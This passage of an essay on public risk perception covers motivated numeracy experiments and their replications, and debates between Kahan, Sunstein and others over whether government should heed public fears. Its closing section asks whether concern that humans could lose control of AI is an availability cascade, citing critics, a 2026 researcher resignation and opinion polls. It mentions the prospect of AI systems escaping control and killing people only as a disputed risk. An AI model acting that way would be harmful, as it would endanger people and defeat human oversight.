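They relied on a distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, effortful thinking (System 2). Shortcuts such as the availability heuristic belong to System 1. If the public is divided over a danger because of such shortcuts, people who are able and inclined to think slowly should make fewer mistakes. Their beliefs should be closer to experts' beliefs, and careful thinkers from opposing political camps should disagree less than other people do.

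Identity-protective cognition predicts instead that the most skilled thinkers in each camp may end up furthest apart. A person who is good at finding flaws in arguments can use that skill on the arguments her friends dislike and spare the ones they like.

Kahan, Peters and others compared these predictions in a survey of 1,540 American adults, published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2012. They tested people's knowledge of basic science and their numeracy (skill with numbers and the habit of using them carefully), and asked how much risk climate change posed. Overall, people with high scores were slightly less worried than people with low scores. People with opposing worldviews also disagreed more when their scores were high. Higher scores went with more concern among egalitarian communitarians and less among hierarchical individualists. Kahan reports that the best reasoners were also the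 most divided over fracking and over the danger of letting citizens carry concealed handguns.

This is good evidence that teaching people more science would not by itself end the dispute over climate change. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because people who know more science may also follow politics more closely and so have a better idea of what their side thinks.

The survey also hardly touches social influence, the mechanism that matters most for cascades. The people in the earlier queue example all reason perfectly and can still raise a false alarm. Better arithmetic would not help them, because they lack one another's evidence.

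### The skin cream and the gun ban

An experiment can test reasoning more directly by giving people a problem with a right answer. Kahan, Dawson and colleagues did this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, with 1,111 American adults in the spring of 2013. Participants took a nine-question numeracy test, and each saw the results of one invented study, either a trial of a cream for skin rashes or a comparison of cities that had and had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The researchers randomly swapped the column headings for some participants, which reversed the correct answer.

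One version of the gun problem, which *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* uses as an illustration, has these numbers:

| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

To see which cities did better, one has to compare proportions:

- With a ban, crime fell in 75 / (223 + 75) ≈ 25 per cent of cities.
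- Without a ban, it fell in 21 / (107 + 21) ≈ 16 per cent.

Crime was therefore more likely to fall in cities with a ban. People can easily conclude the opposite because by far the largest number in the table, 223, is the number of cities with a ban where crime rose. Crime fell in only 75 cities with a ban, so the ban seems to have failed in most of the places that tried it, but that comparison ignores the cities without a ban. Crime rose in fewer of those cities, 107, only because the table includes less than half as many of them.

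Across all the versions, 59 per cent of people chose the wrong answer, which is worse than guessing. Numeracy helped a great deal with the skin cream problem. Three quarters of those who scored in the top tenth for numeracy got it right, and their politics made no noticeable difference. Only 57 per cent of the top tenth got the gun ban problem right. Conservative participants had scored higher on the numeracy test by an average of 0.3 of a question, so neither camp was much worse with numbers.

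The researchers then used a statistical model to compare people who got seven numeracy questions right with those who got three right. The next table gives the model's estimate, in percentage points, of how much more likely the more numerate people were to read the gun data correctly.

| What the data showed | Liberal Democrats | Conservative Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Crime more likely to fall with a ban | 32 (± 20) | 3 (± 16) |
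| Crime more likely to rise with a ban | 11 (± 20) | 21 (± 16) |

Numeracy clearly helped people when the right answer suited their politics, but not when it didn't. As a result, people whose politics it suited did better than the others by 25 points among the less numerate and 45 points among the more numerate. This extra bias among people who are good with numbers became known as motivated numeracy.

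Kahan and colleagues think this happens because people mainly make the effort to check answers they dislike. A conservative who glances at the city table gets the impression that the ban failed, is satisfied, and stops. A liberal who gets the same impression looks again, but only a numerate one is likely to find the mistake.

If that is right, the experiment supports Sunstein's view more than Kahan's group suggest. The numerate conservative who misreads the table has accepted an answer he reached by a mental shortcut, and his values only affected whether he checked it. Skilled people went wrong because they used their skill selectively, not because careful thinking misled them.

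The evidence for motivated numeracy was also thin. The gap among the more numerate was 20 points wider than among the less numerate, with a margin of error of 16. The result depends heavily on some 55 people, because about a tenth of participants got seven or more numeracy questions right and roughly half of those saw the skin-cream problem instead of the gun problem. Most of the widening also came from one version of the gun problem. By the table's figures, the gap grew by 29 points when the data favoured the ban and by 10 when they did not.

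### Did the result hold up?

Most researchers who repeated the experiment found political bias, but did not find that it was stronger among more numerate people. *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) reported this result. *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2019) reported much the same among 746 western Europeans who read data about immigration. In a study of refugee policy by Lind and others, 69 per cent of people read the data correctly when it suited their politics and 51 per cent when it did not, but numeracy did not widen the gap. An Australian study of climate change did reproduce the original finding.

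Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) did not find even the ordinary bias when the subject was COVID-19. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, they gave 1,114 people data about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans read the data about equally well, although Americans were arguing bitterly about all four.

Kahan and Peters defended their result by arguing that the failed replications had used small samples of easily recruited people, and that the effect could only be expected in a large sample of typical Americans. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) met that objection in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* by using a randomly sampled panel, which one of the original researchers confirmed was representative enough. In January 2022 they tested 2,355 Americans, using the original numbers and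 five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

People were 9 percentage points more likely to read the data correctly when it suited their politics. Numerate people did better than others by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the political gap was larger among the less numerate (19 points) than among the more numerate (2 points), although chance could explain that difference. The sample was split five ways, so only about 470 people saw the gun problem, somewhat fewer than in the original experiment. The result for all five topics together is much stronger evidence.

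*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, which Persson and colleagues published in 2021, had less clear-cut results. "Preregistered" means that the researchers committed to a plan before collecting data, so they couldn't pick whichever analysis gave the result they wanted. Stagnaro and colleagues class the results as mixed, while *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists the study among those that did not find the effect.

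The evidence now weighs against motivated numeracy as a general rule, but the large replication is also a problem for Sunstein's side. If careless thinking caused political bias, the bias should have been smaller among the people best able to think carefully, and across the five topics it wasn't. Numerate people in both camps made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes still leaned towards their own side.

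### People who start from different beliefs

Tappin, Rand and the psychologist Gordon Pennycook had earlier argued that this lean may come from people relying on what they already believe about a subject, rather than from a wish to protect anything. Relying on prior beliefs is often sensible. For example, someone who reads that a new study has found smoking to be harmless should suspect a mistake.

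Suppose that a quick look at a table like the one about cities gives the right answer two times in three. Ann and Ben both glance at it and get the impression that crime was more likely to rise with a ban. Before looking, Ann thought there was an 80 per cent chance that a study would find this, and Ben thought there was a 20 per cent chance. They should now put the probability that their impression is correct at:

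- Ann: (0.8 × 2/3) / (0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3) ≈ 89 per cent
- Ben: (0.2 × 2/3) / (0.2 × 2/3 + 0.8 × 1/3) ≈ 33 per cent

Ann has little reason to look again, but Ben should suspect that he has misread the table. If both are numerate, Ben will find the right answer and Ann will not. If neither is numerate, Ben will probably still get it wrong after looking again. So even if Ann and Ben follow the same sensible rule and want only the truth, they can produce the whole pattern that Kahan's group attributed to protecting an identity, including the wider gap among the numerate.

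One result of the original experiment supports the same conclusion. A person with average politics and average numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to read the gun data correctly when it counted against the ban. Kahan and colleagues had not expected this, and suggested that many people, whatever their politics, had assumed a ban would not work. If so, a prior belief affected how people read the numbers, independently of party loyalty.

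Stagnaro and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring what people already believed about the topic. People were 6 points more likely to be right when the answer matched their prior belief, but the effect of political identity fell only from 9 points to 8. Prior beliefs therefore seem to add to political bias more than they explain it. However, a survey measures such beliefs imperfectly, so some of the remaining 8 points could come from beliefs the questions missed.

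This defence of the biased reader also has limits. The participants' task was to say what the data showed, and someone who distrusts a study can still report its findings correctly. Ann's 80 per cent also needs a basis. If she got it from friends who had all relied on one another, she is reasoning well from a belief she had little reason to hold.

### Does it help to make the evidence easier?

If bias depends on difficulty, clearer information should reduce it. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, using a subject that divides Europeans. The study again gave participants invented numbers and asked them whether German towns that allowed Muslim prayer rooms saw more or less support for Islamic extremism. Participants solved the problem once without help and then saw it again with help.

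In the first experiment, which had 974 British residents, the researchers explained how to do the calculation. This reduced the bias only slightly. In the second, they added percentages to the table, like printing the 25 and 16 per cent next to the figures for the cities. This reduced the bias substantially. Participants in both experiments got a second look, so that alone can't explain the improvement.

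An earlier attempt by Baker and others reduced the bias only a little. They chose numbers that made the difference between the groups more obvious, but people still had to work out the proportions themselves. These studies suggest that people will often accept an unwelcome result if they can see it without effort. That supports Sunstein, who wants government to publish clear estimates of risk. But in a real dispute people can also question who collected the figures, as the residents of Love Canal did, and presenting the figures as percentages does not resolve that objection.

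In *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, a German study from September 2026, Stolp, Finn and colleagues looked for bias in people's factual beliefs. They asked 1,359 people to judge whether claims about climate and migration were true. The correct answers suited the left for some claims and the right for others. For example, the claim that Germany's greenhouse gas emissions are still rising every year is false, and saying so suits the right. The researchers measured bias by how much better people did on one kind of claim than on the other.

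The strength of this bias was almost unrelated to education. People who knew more about politics were slightly more biased (a correlation of 0.15), but political knowledge accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation. People who were better at telling true claims from false ones were very slightly less biased. These results give little support to the idea that bias comes from ignorance or that sophistication makes it much worse. However, the knowledge tests were not very reliable, so the true links may be stronger.

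Political values predicted the direction of people's bias much better than party did. Together with age and sex, they explained 45 per cent of the variation, and adding party raised this by only 2 points. This looks like Sunstein's normative bias, but the link is partly built into the measures, as it was in Dake's scale for equality, because one of the strongest predictors was opposition to immigration and many of the claims were about migration. A person who reads a left-wing newspaper may also have learned more facts that suit the left, without judging the evidence unfairly.

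### Dangers that nobody takes sides over

Kahan and colleagues agree with Sunstein that most dangers, such as radiation from mobile phones, do not divide people. They argue that on these subjects people at every level of scientific understanding mostly hold views close to the best evidence, and that there is every reason to think better reasoners come closer.

The skin-cream problem is a small example, since numerate people of all politics did better on it. In 2011, the psychologist Marjaana Lindeman found that people who rely on intuition have more faith in ineffective treatments such as homeopathy. *Numerate people are less likely to be biased by regular science reporting*, from 2025, found that numerate American students were less likely to be misled by ordinary news articles about health research. According to the paper, political bias might outweigh this advantage on controversial risks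 such as guns and climate change.

Better reasoners tend to move towards the experts' views on uncontested dangers, as Sunstein's account predicts. They may do so partly by knowing whom to trust rather than by checking the science themselves. Kahan and colleagues point out that everyone, including scientists, relies on far more science than they could understand in detail.

The 1989 Alar scare was probably more like the fear of phone radiation than the dispute over guns, because schools and shops of every sort reacted in the same way. If the panic did come mainly from error, parents who understood how much the dose matters should have been calmer than other parents, whatever their politics. Nobody measured this at the time.

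A danger can also move from one group to the other. Kahan and colleagues think a factual question can become a test of loyalty, by accident or by design. Once that happens, half the public may treat an official's clear estimate as propaganda. Sunstein's remedies would therefore work best if government used them before people took sides.

### Can it be rational to believe something false?

Kahan's group have another reason for refusing to call cultural cognition an error. An ordinary citizen does not suffer for being wrong about climate change, but like the hunter who changes his mind about guns, she may suffer for breaking with her friends. Believing what they believe is therefore good for her. Kahan and colleagues call this "expressive rationality", a term they take from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and others. They add that it can be disastrous if everyone does it, because a society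 whose members all believe what suits their friends will be slow to notice real dangers.

Expressive rationality explains why people keep reasoning from their values, but not why anyone else should share the beliefs they reach. Kuran and Sunstein had already accepted that people can sensibly repeat a belief to protect their reputations, and still thought the resulting cascade could be badly wrong. Expressive rationality extends this point from what people say to what they sincerely believe. In both cases, the fact that a belief benefits the person who repeats or holds it is not evidence about the danger.

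The argument also assumes that believers do not suffer from their own mistakes. That is roughly true of a voter in Ohio with opinions about storing nuclear waste in Nevada, but it was not true of a mother at Love Canal deciding whether to let her children play in the basement. She would have to live with the consequences of a mistake in either direction, so she had a strong reason to get the facts right, whatever her neighbours thought.

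Effort and intelligence do not guarantee the truth either. An engineer who is proud of his company might spend his weekends studying research that links one of its solvents to cancer, and find a real flaw in every study. He might never look as hard at the studies that cleared the solvent, which have flaws just as serious. He could be further from the truth than his neighbours, even though he would have done far more work and would not be using the availability heuristic or reacting to a frightening news report. The climate survey suggests that such people exist, because the hierarchical individualists who knew the most science were the least worried about a danger that climate scientists overwhelmingly consider serious.

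Kahan and Slovic therefore had good reason to doubt that mental shortcuts explain all cultural disagreement about risk. But Sunstein's complaint was about false beliefs, and a belief can be false even when someone has thought hard about it, as the engineer's is if the solvent causes cancer.

Correcting him would not change his values. He could accept that the solvent causes cancer and still argue that workers who know the risk should be free to take it for higher pay. His colleagues might disagree, but they could not refute him with another study of the solvent.

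## Should government act on fears that experts think mistaken?

In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein wrote that democratic governments "should respond to people's values, not to their blunders". His example is a risk that citizens put at 1 in 500,000 when it is really 1 in 500. If five million people face the risk, citizens expect 10 deaths, but the true figure is 10,000. They may oppose regulation because they think it costs too much to save 10 lives, and that may be a reasonable view. But if the government knew the true figure, hardly anyone would want it to let 10,000 people die out of respect for public opinion.

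The example is persuasive partly because its citizens underestimate the risk. Suppose instead that they put the risk at 1 in 500 when it is 1 in 500,000, and that they think preventing a death is worth up to $10 million. They will support spending up to $100 billion, but by their own standard, the 10 lives actually at risk justify only $100 million. A government that spent the larger sum would be doing what people asked while ignoring how they weigh lives against money. This mistake is harder to see, because nobody can name the people whom the money would have saved elsewhere.

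Sunstein therefore denies that experts who ignore mistaken fears are overruling the public. As Kahan summarises the argument, people would disown a fear if they knew it came from faulty reasoning, so the experts are acting on the preferences people would have after careful thought.

### Can experts remove the errors and keep the values?

Kahan and colleagues replied that Sunstein's attempt to do this "borders on incoherence". They argued that a person who learned that her worldview had biased her reading of the evidence would probably still think her values justified the policy. Experts who disregard her belief about the danger are therefore disregarding part of her view of how people should live, a subject on which they have no special knowledge.

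Kahan later gave two examples. Some people object to nuclear power because it leaves future generations to deal with toxic waste. An analyst can estimate the chance that those generations will find a solution, but the objectors think it wrong to rely on that chance at all. Some opponents of a handgun ban think it servile to depend entirely on the state for protection, so a study showing that a ban saves lives doesn't address their objection. Although an analysis that counts only lives and money looks neutral, it favors one side in both disputes.

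Even choosing what to count can involve a value judgement. Kahneman, in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), describes Sunstein as measuring benefits in lives saved, or perhaps in years of life. Suppose one programme would save ten 75-year-olds with 10 years each left to live, and another would save three children with 70 years each. The first saves more lives, but the second saves more years of life (210 against 100), and no scientific finding can show which measure is right.

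These examples show that cost-benefit analysis can leave out things people care about, but not that false beliefs deserve respect, since opponents of nuclear power could accept every number in the analysis and still object. Kahan and Slovic partly conceded this in their reply to Sunstein. They said they were ambivalent about when culturally shaped beliefs should count, and that they had overstated their position if they had seemed to want democracies to respect all such beliefs, however wrong.

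Kahan's group also saw a danger in giving people what they ask for, because it can mean taking sides between moral outlooks, which a liberal state is not supposed to do. Kahan thinks some people want strict drug laws less to protect health than to mark drug users as deviant. Patients who calmly accept much larger risks from surgery, but insist on knowing whether the surgeon has HIV, may be expressing disapproval of groups they associate with AIDS.

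This led Kahan's group to what they considered the best defence of Sunstein. Cost-benefit analysis is expressed only in lives and dollars, so it hides that one group's vision of society has won, and may protect the law from a cultural fight. Kahan jokingly called this Sunstein's "secret ambition", and said he was very unsure whether the defence succeeded. It works only if the losers believe that the analysis is neutral. But in a 2007 article, Kahan argued that losers tend to hear claims of neutrality as smugness. If he is right, the technical language will prevent such fights mainly on subjects where people have not yet taken sides.

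### What would people want if they knew the facts?

Writing in the journal *Les ateliers de l'éthique*, Christiansen and Hallsson (2017), in *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk*, tried to state Sunstein's principle more exactly. They point out that a demand to ban something is neither purely a value nor purely a belief about facts. An ideally rational citizen would calculate the expected value of each policy:

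expected value = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*v*ₙ

Each *p* is the probability of an outcome under that policy, and each *v* is how good or bad she thinks the outcome would be. She would support the policy with the highest total. Science can correct her probabilities but not her values. Christiansen and Hallsson conclude that government should ideally respond to fact-corrected preferences, the ones people would have if they kept their values but had the facts right.

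But nobody can observe these preferences. Suppose that in 1989 a mother believed the Natural Resources Defense Council's estimate that Alar gave a child a 1 in 4,200 chance of cancer, and that she valued preventing a cancer at $10 million. A ban would have been worth about $2,400 per child to her, but only about $140 by the EPA's figures, which imply a risk of about 1 in 73,000. If a ban added $50 to the cost of feeding each child, she would have wanted it on either estimate. If it added $500, she would have changed her mind on learning the EPA's figures. An official who knows only that her estimate is wrong can't tell what she would want if she knew the right one. He would also need to know how she values health against money, which she may never have worked out herself.

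The only sure method would be to get every citizen to sincerely accept the facts and then ask them what they wanted, which no government can do. Christiansen and Hallsson call this a dilemma. If government follows the demands people actually make, it acts partly on false beliefs, but if it ignores them, it may also ignore the values behind them. President Carter faced this choice at Love Canal in 1980. He ordered the second evacuation, which lent support to a fear based on a bad chromosome study, but refusing would also have dismissed the residents' fair complaint that they could not sell their homes.

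### Can prices reveal people's values?

Cost-benefit analysis is meant to avoid the dilemma by taking probabilities from science and values from what people pay or accept. Suppose workers will take a job with an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of death each year for another $100 a year. Among 100,000 such workers, we would expect one extra death a year and the extra pay would total $10 million, so the analyst values preventing a death at $10 million. Sunstein thinks this method follows people's own judgements about risk. He admits that analysts don't yet allow enough for differences between people, but considers that a practical problem.

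Christiansen and Hallsson doubt that the risks people accept at work show what they would accept elsewhere. A man who takes a dangerous job for $100 might refuse any sum to expose his daughter to the same risk. When surveys instead ask people directly what they would pay, the answers can contain the errors that Sunstein wants to keep out of policy.

Sunstein's arsenic experiment shows how large this problem can be. Dividing the students' average offer by the risk gives the value they implicitly put on preventing one cancer. With the plain description, this value was about $71 million when the risk was 1 in a million, but about $19 million when it was 1 in 100,000. An analyst could make preventing cancer look nearly four times as valuable by asking about the smaller risk.

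Some people refuse to name a price, or name zero or an implausibly large sum, because they object to pricing the thing at all. Analysts usually discard these answers, although they come from people whose values the method most needs to capture.

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette made related criticisms when she reviewed Sunstein's *Risk and Reason* (2002) for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. She had a stake in the dispute, since the book criticised her work and, she says, badly misrepresented it. She thinks philosophers who reject cost-benefit analysis are wrong, but she objects that Sunstein treats a crude version of it as sufficient.

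In particular, he relies on what people would pay to avoid a risk and leaves out what they would demand to accept it. A poor family might be able to pay only $200 to keep an incinerator off their street, but refuse to accept it for less than $50,000. Asking what they would pay assumes that the owner is entitled to build the incinerator, while asking what they would accept assumes that the family is entitled to clean air. Analysts therefore have to decide who has the right before they can choose which question to ask.

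Shrader-Frechette also objects to how Sunstein compares risks. Sunstein thought it irrational to demand spending on industrial pollution, which he said killed 60,000 Americans a year, while neglecting programmes to improve diet and exercise. She replies that people have a right to choose what they eat, but the fact that bad diets kill more people doesn't give companies a right to put their waste into other people's air and water. This is a good reason to give victims of pollution some priority. But as in the example of the ski resort and the chemical plant, it can't justify meeting every demand regardless of how few lives are at stake.

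Sunstein allows agencies to consider matters other than money. Shrader-Frechette calls this permission half-hearted, because he recommends dropping particular rules, including one on child car seats, on the basis of market figures alone. He also argues that costly rules can kill, since they may destroy jobs and poorer people tend to die younger. She objects that he gives no statistical evidence that regulation usually makes people poorer. Regulation need not always have that effect. For example, the EPA expected apple growers as a whole to gain slightly from a ban on Alar.

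### Should a false belief count because it expresses a value?

Christiansen and Hallsson agree with Kahan's group that cost-benefit analysis can miss people's values. But they don't accept that a false belief's cultural origin is a reason for government to act on it.

If people would want the same policy whatever the facts were, as Kahan's group suggest, their demands would need no correction and government could follow them. Christiansen and Hallsson reply that the evidence doesn't show that people are so stubborn. In some experiments, reducing people's bias has also brought opponents closer together on policy. In a 2008 article on self-defence trials, Kahan and his colleague Donald Braman themselves suspected that people would give up their verdicts if they realised that their values had distorted their view of the facts.

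A demand might also deserve less respect if people stuck to it after accepting that the facts were against it. Suppose hierarchical individualists accepted that a factory's emissions were making its neighbours seriously ill, but still opposed any limits. Christiansen and Hallsson think that these people could only be disregarding the victims' welfare, and that egalitarians who accepted that the emissions were harmless, but still wanted to restrict them, could only be acting from general hostility to industry.

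This needs some qualification, because people can have respectable reasons for tolerating a serious danger. A libertarian might argue that the factory's workers knew the risk and took the job for higher pay, but he could not say the same of neighbours who never agreed to breathe the fumes. Christiansen and Hallsson also accept that people who had merely overestimated a real danger may reasonably want the same policy after learning the true figure, like the mother who would still ban Alar for $50 a child.

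Kahan's group could make the stronger but odd claim that contradicting a person's factual belief itself overrides her values. Suppose the government had banned Alar because redder apples were not worth even a tiny risk, and had also announced that the risk was tiny. Frightened parents would have got exactly the policy they wanted, yet on this claim the government would still have overridden their values by telling them the truth.

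Culture does create one more problem for cost-benefit analysis. A man who admires business leaders might admire them less if he came to believe that a local factory was poisoning people. An analysis that combined the true risk with his present values would mispredict what he would then want. Christiansen and Hallsson see this as a reason to let people discuss the evidence and change their minds, rather than to act on their earlier beliefs.

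### Is fear itself a harm?

Kahneman, who admired both Slovic and Sunstein, took a middle position in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. He agreed with Sunstein that availability cascades distort public spending, but also with Slovic that policymakers should not ignore widespread fears, even unreasonable ones. Fear is painful and can stop people from living normally, so he thought government should protect the public from fear as well as from real dangers. He wanted policy to combine experts' knowledge with the public's emotions, and he took seriously Slovic's warning that the public will reject experts' policies if experts shut those emotions out.

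Counting fear as a cost can change the result of a cost-benefit analysis. Suppose that in 1989 ten million parents would each have paid $10 to stop worrying about Alar in apples. A ban that ended their worry would have been worth $100 million to them, more than the EPA's highest estimate of what a ban would cost society at the 1988 level of use. So the ban would have been worthwhile even if Alar had been harmless.

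The parents' relief would have been a real benefit. But if government always counts such relief, campaigners can strengthen the case for a policy just by frightening more people. And if government could have calmed most parents more cheaply, say by spending $5 million on clear information, their worry would have added little to the case for a ban.

Sunstein thought that discussing an unlikely danger, even to reassure people, tends to make them more worried, so the best approach may be to change the subject and wait. That might work for shark attacks, but it would have been a bad policy at Love Canal in 1978, when officials did not yet know what the families nearest the dump were breathing. Changing the subject also makes it harder for the public to discover when officials are wrong.

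### Changing how people hear the facts

Kahan is more hopeful. He thinks people are less prone to identity-protective cognition when evidence comes with a message that fits their values. He calls one version of this "expressive overdetermination", which means giving a policy several meanings so that each group can see its own values in it.

In a 2015 experiment, Kahan and others gave people a study warning that existing limits on emissions would not prevent an environmental catastrophe. Hierarchical individualists were more likely to consider the study valid if they had first read that the world would need geoengineering, the large-scale use of technology to alter the climate. Unlike limits on industry, geoengineering gives engineers and companies an admirable role.

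Kahan's legal example, a French abortion statute, is less reassuring. The statute allowed abortion only in an "emergency" but did not define the word, and nobody could question a woman's statement that she was in one. Its wording reflected conservatives' view that abortion is a grave matter, but in practice it gave women access to abortion. Christiansen and Hallsson object that conservatives who sincerely opposed abortion outside emergencies got only the word "emergency". So framing can win a group's consent without giving weight to its values. It could also make a false claim easier to accept.

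Deliberation is a better way to estimate what people would want if they had the facts right. A government could choose 400 citizens at random, give them several days with the evidence and experts from opposing sides, and ask what policy they wanted. If everyone invited took part, the result would usually be within about 5 percentage points of what the whole public would say after the same process. Christiansen and Hallsson cite studies in which discussion between people with opposing outlooks brought their factual beliefs closer together. Sunstein's worry that discussion makes groups more extreme applies mainly to groups whose members already agree.

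But somebody has to choose the evidence, and citizens who did not take part may not trust the result, especially if they already distrust officials, as people did at Love Canal. Kahan's group also gave little detail about how such institutions would work. *Risk regulation* (2006), on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, called their proposals "rather vague".

With deliberation, officials need not decide beforehand whether a fear is an error or a value. In *Diverse Conceptions of Emotions in Risk Regulation*, the law professor Peter Huang replied to Kahan that no single theory fits every emotion, person and situation. Some fears are biases and others express values, and the same person's fear may change from one to the other. If he is right, a government that always heeds public fear, or always ignores it, will often be wrong.

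### When the experts disagree

Christiansen and Hallsson mostly discuss dangers that scientists agree about. Scientists disagreed about Alar in 1989, and experts now disagree about whether humans could lose control of AI. In such cases, government has no single set of facts it can use to correct the public's beliefs.

Sunstein's principle is much less useful here, because officials can't dismiss a belief as a blunder if competent scientists share it. Christiansen and Hallsson argue that science can rule out beliefs that conflict with the evidence, but experts have no special authority to choose among the estimates that remain. The public's view of how cautious to be can properly influence that choice. A parent who believed the Natural Resources Defense Council in 1989 was relying on one side of a scientific dispute, unlike the caller who wondered whether apple juice belonged in a toxic waste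 dump.

Disagreement can also justify much more caution than most experts recommend. Suppose that in Sunstein's example some experts put the risk at 1 in 500,000 and others at 1 in 500, so that they predict 10 deaths and 10,000 deaths. The government should then expect:

- If it gives each estimate equal weight: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10,000 = 5,005 deaths.
- If it gives the higher estimate a weight of only 10 per cent: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,009 deaths.

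Even in the second case, it should expect about 100 times as many deaths as most experts do. Citizens who demand strong protection may therefore be reasoning well, if the alarming estimate deserves a 10 per cent weight. If it deserves a weight of only 1 in 100,000, it adds just 0.1 of a death. People should give a frightening estimate much weight only if there is evidence for it.

According to Shrader-Frechette, risk estimates are often very uncertain even when experts don't openly disagree. She says that estimates based on mathematical models are typically wrong by a factor of 10,000 to a million. If an estimate of 1 in a million were wrong by a factor of 10,000, the real risk could be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10 billion. She also reports that in 2002 the International Atomic Energy Agency found at least a hundred-million-fold uncertainty in the radiation doses predicted for Yucca Mountain, a proposed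 nuclear waste site in Nevada.

Shrader-Frechette gives no source for the general claim, and it doesn't apply to hazards such as car crashes, for which there are good records of deaths. She also treats the Yucca Mountain figure mainly as a reason for fear, although a model that uncertain could just as easily have overstated the doses. But if errors are anywhere near this large, a table that ranks modelled hazards by cost per life saved is nearly worthless. Government can't solve the problem by trusting experts' judgement either. She cites work by Kahneman and Tversky showing that, without data on how often something happens, even people with doctorates in statistics can make the same mistakes as everyone else.

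The democratic argument of Kahan's group is stronger when experts disagree, because scientists' worldviews also affect their opinions about risk. A minister who chooses between two groups of scientists may be choosing between two visions of society, and voters have a good claim to a say in that choice. But this is no reason to think that voters estimate the danger more accurately.

Any estimate the government chooses will probably suit one cultural group better than another. Christiansen and Hallsson discuss gun control, assuming that scientists don't know whether it saves lives. If it were illegitimate to act on a belief that suits one group, a government could neither pass a gun law nor refuse to pass one, yet it must do one or the other. They conclude that both choices are legitimate. The losing side can call the decision unwise, but it cannot say that the state has wrongly imposed a worldview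 on it.

Shrader-Frechette's argument about consent does not depend on which scientists are right, as long as there is some real risk. Kahneman's argument doesn't either, because fear is unpleasant whether or not the danger is real.

Cost-benefit analysis is still useful because it can show whether the experts' disagreement matters for policy. If banning Alar had cost $50 a child, the mother in the example would have wanted the ban whichever estimate was right, and the government would not have needed to wait for scientists to agree. If it had cost $500, the right decision would have depended on whose estimate was better, and waiting for better experiments, as the EPA had done after 1985, might have been worthwhile.

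## What would have to be true for AI concern to be an availability cascade?

When scientists disagreed about Alar, they could test its breakdown product on more mice. Experts have no comparable experiment for whether people could lose control of AI. Some critics think alarm about losing control is spreading for reasons that have little to do with evidence.

### Who says that AI concern is a panic?

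In his essay *Availability Cascades*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calls Kuran and Sunstein's article the most important paper he has come across in 20 years, but he never mentions AI. He attacked AI concern in a separate 2023 essay for his firm, a16z, calling it a "full-blown moral panic" and describing such panics as a "social contagion".

Other critics use similar words. *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023) describes a "tech panic" over systems that produce text, images and music, and urges lawmakers to hold off on new rules for them. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls fear of extinction the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong.

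The computer engineer Bryan Cantrill came closest to describing a cascade. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed with Coxon and said the company had no plan yet. Coxon and Hubinger both put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

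Cantrill replied on his blog, The Observation Deck, in *The contagion of fear* (2026). As a student, he pranked a room full of people by telling them a virus was spreading through their computers, and some still believed it after he confessed. He thinks Coxon probably caught his fear from someone else. Cantrill describes an informational cascade, without naming it, when he writes that once such a fear takes hold, "the sheer number of frightened experts becomes its own kind of evidence".

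Neither Kuran and Sunstein nor any prominent critic appears to have explicitly called AI concern an availability cascade. Anyone making that charge has to combine Kuran and Sunstein's theory with the critics' looser talk of panic and contagion.

### Spread and error

The ideas of a moral panic and an availability cascade do not combine neatly. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, define a moral panic as public outrage that far exceeds the objective harm, so anyone who uses the term assumes that the danger is small. Kuran and Sunstein accept that "availability cascade" carries no such assumption. Andreessen likewise writes that nobody can judge how important a topic is from whether there is a cascade or how large it is. Even in his essay on AI, he concedes that people in a moral panic may have something real to worry about.

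The charge therefore consists of two claims. The claim about spread is that most worried people would worry much less if they had not heard others say AI is dangerous. For this to be true, they must have little evidence of their own. Their concern should also rise with publicity more than with what AI can do, and people with doubts should tend to go along or keep quiet.

The claim about error is that the danger is much smaller than worried people think. This can be true or false regardless of how the concern spread. Fear of AI-assisted cyberattacks might spread through alarming headlines and still be justified. A thousand engineers who each formed their view alone might also all overestimate the risk of losing control of AI.

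Both claims also depend on which harm people have in mind, since fear of unemployment could be a cascade even if fear of misuse is not. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing so on their own.

### Has fear of extinction followed the news?

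In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had recently published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. YouGov repeated the question that November, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late-2024 poll with the same wording.

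Later polls asked different questions. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a survey that YouGov ran for Yahoo News in October 2025. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey by the magazine *The Argument*. The last row of the table comes from the Quinnipiac poll.

| Date | Respondents | Opinion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
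| April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
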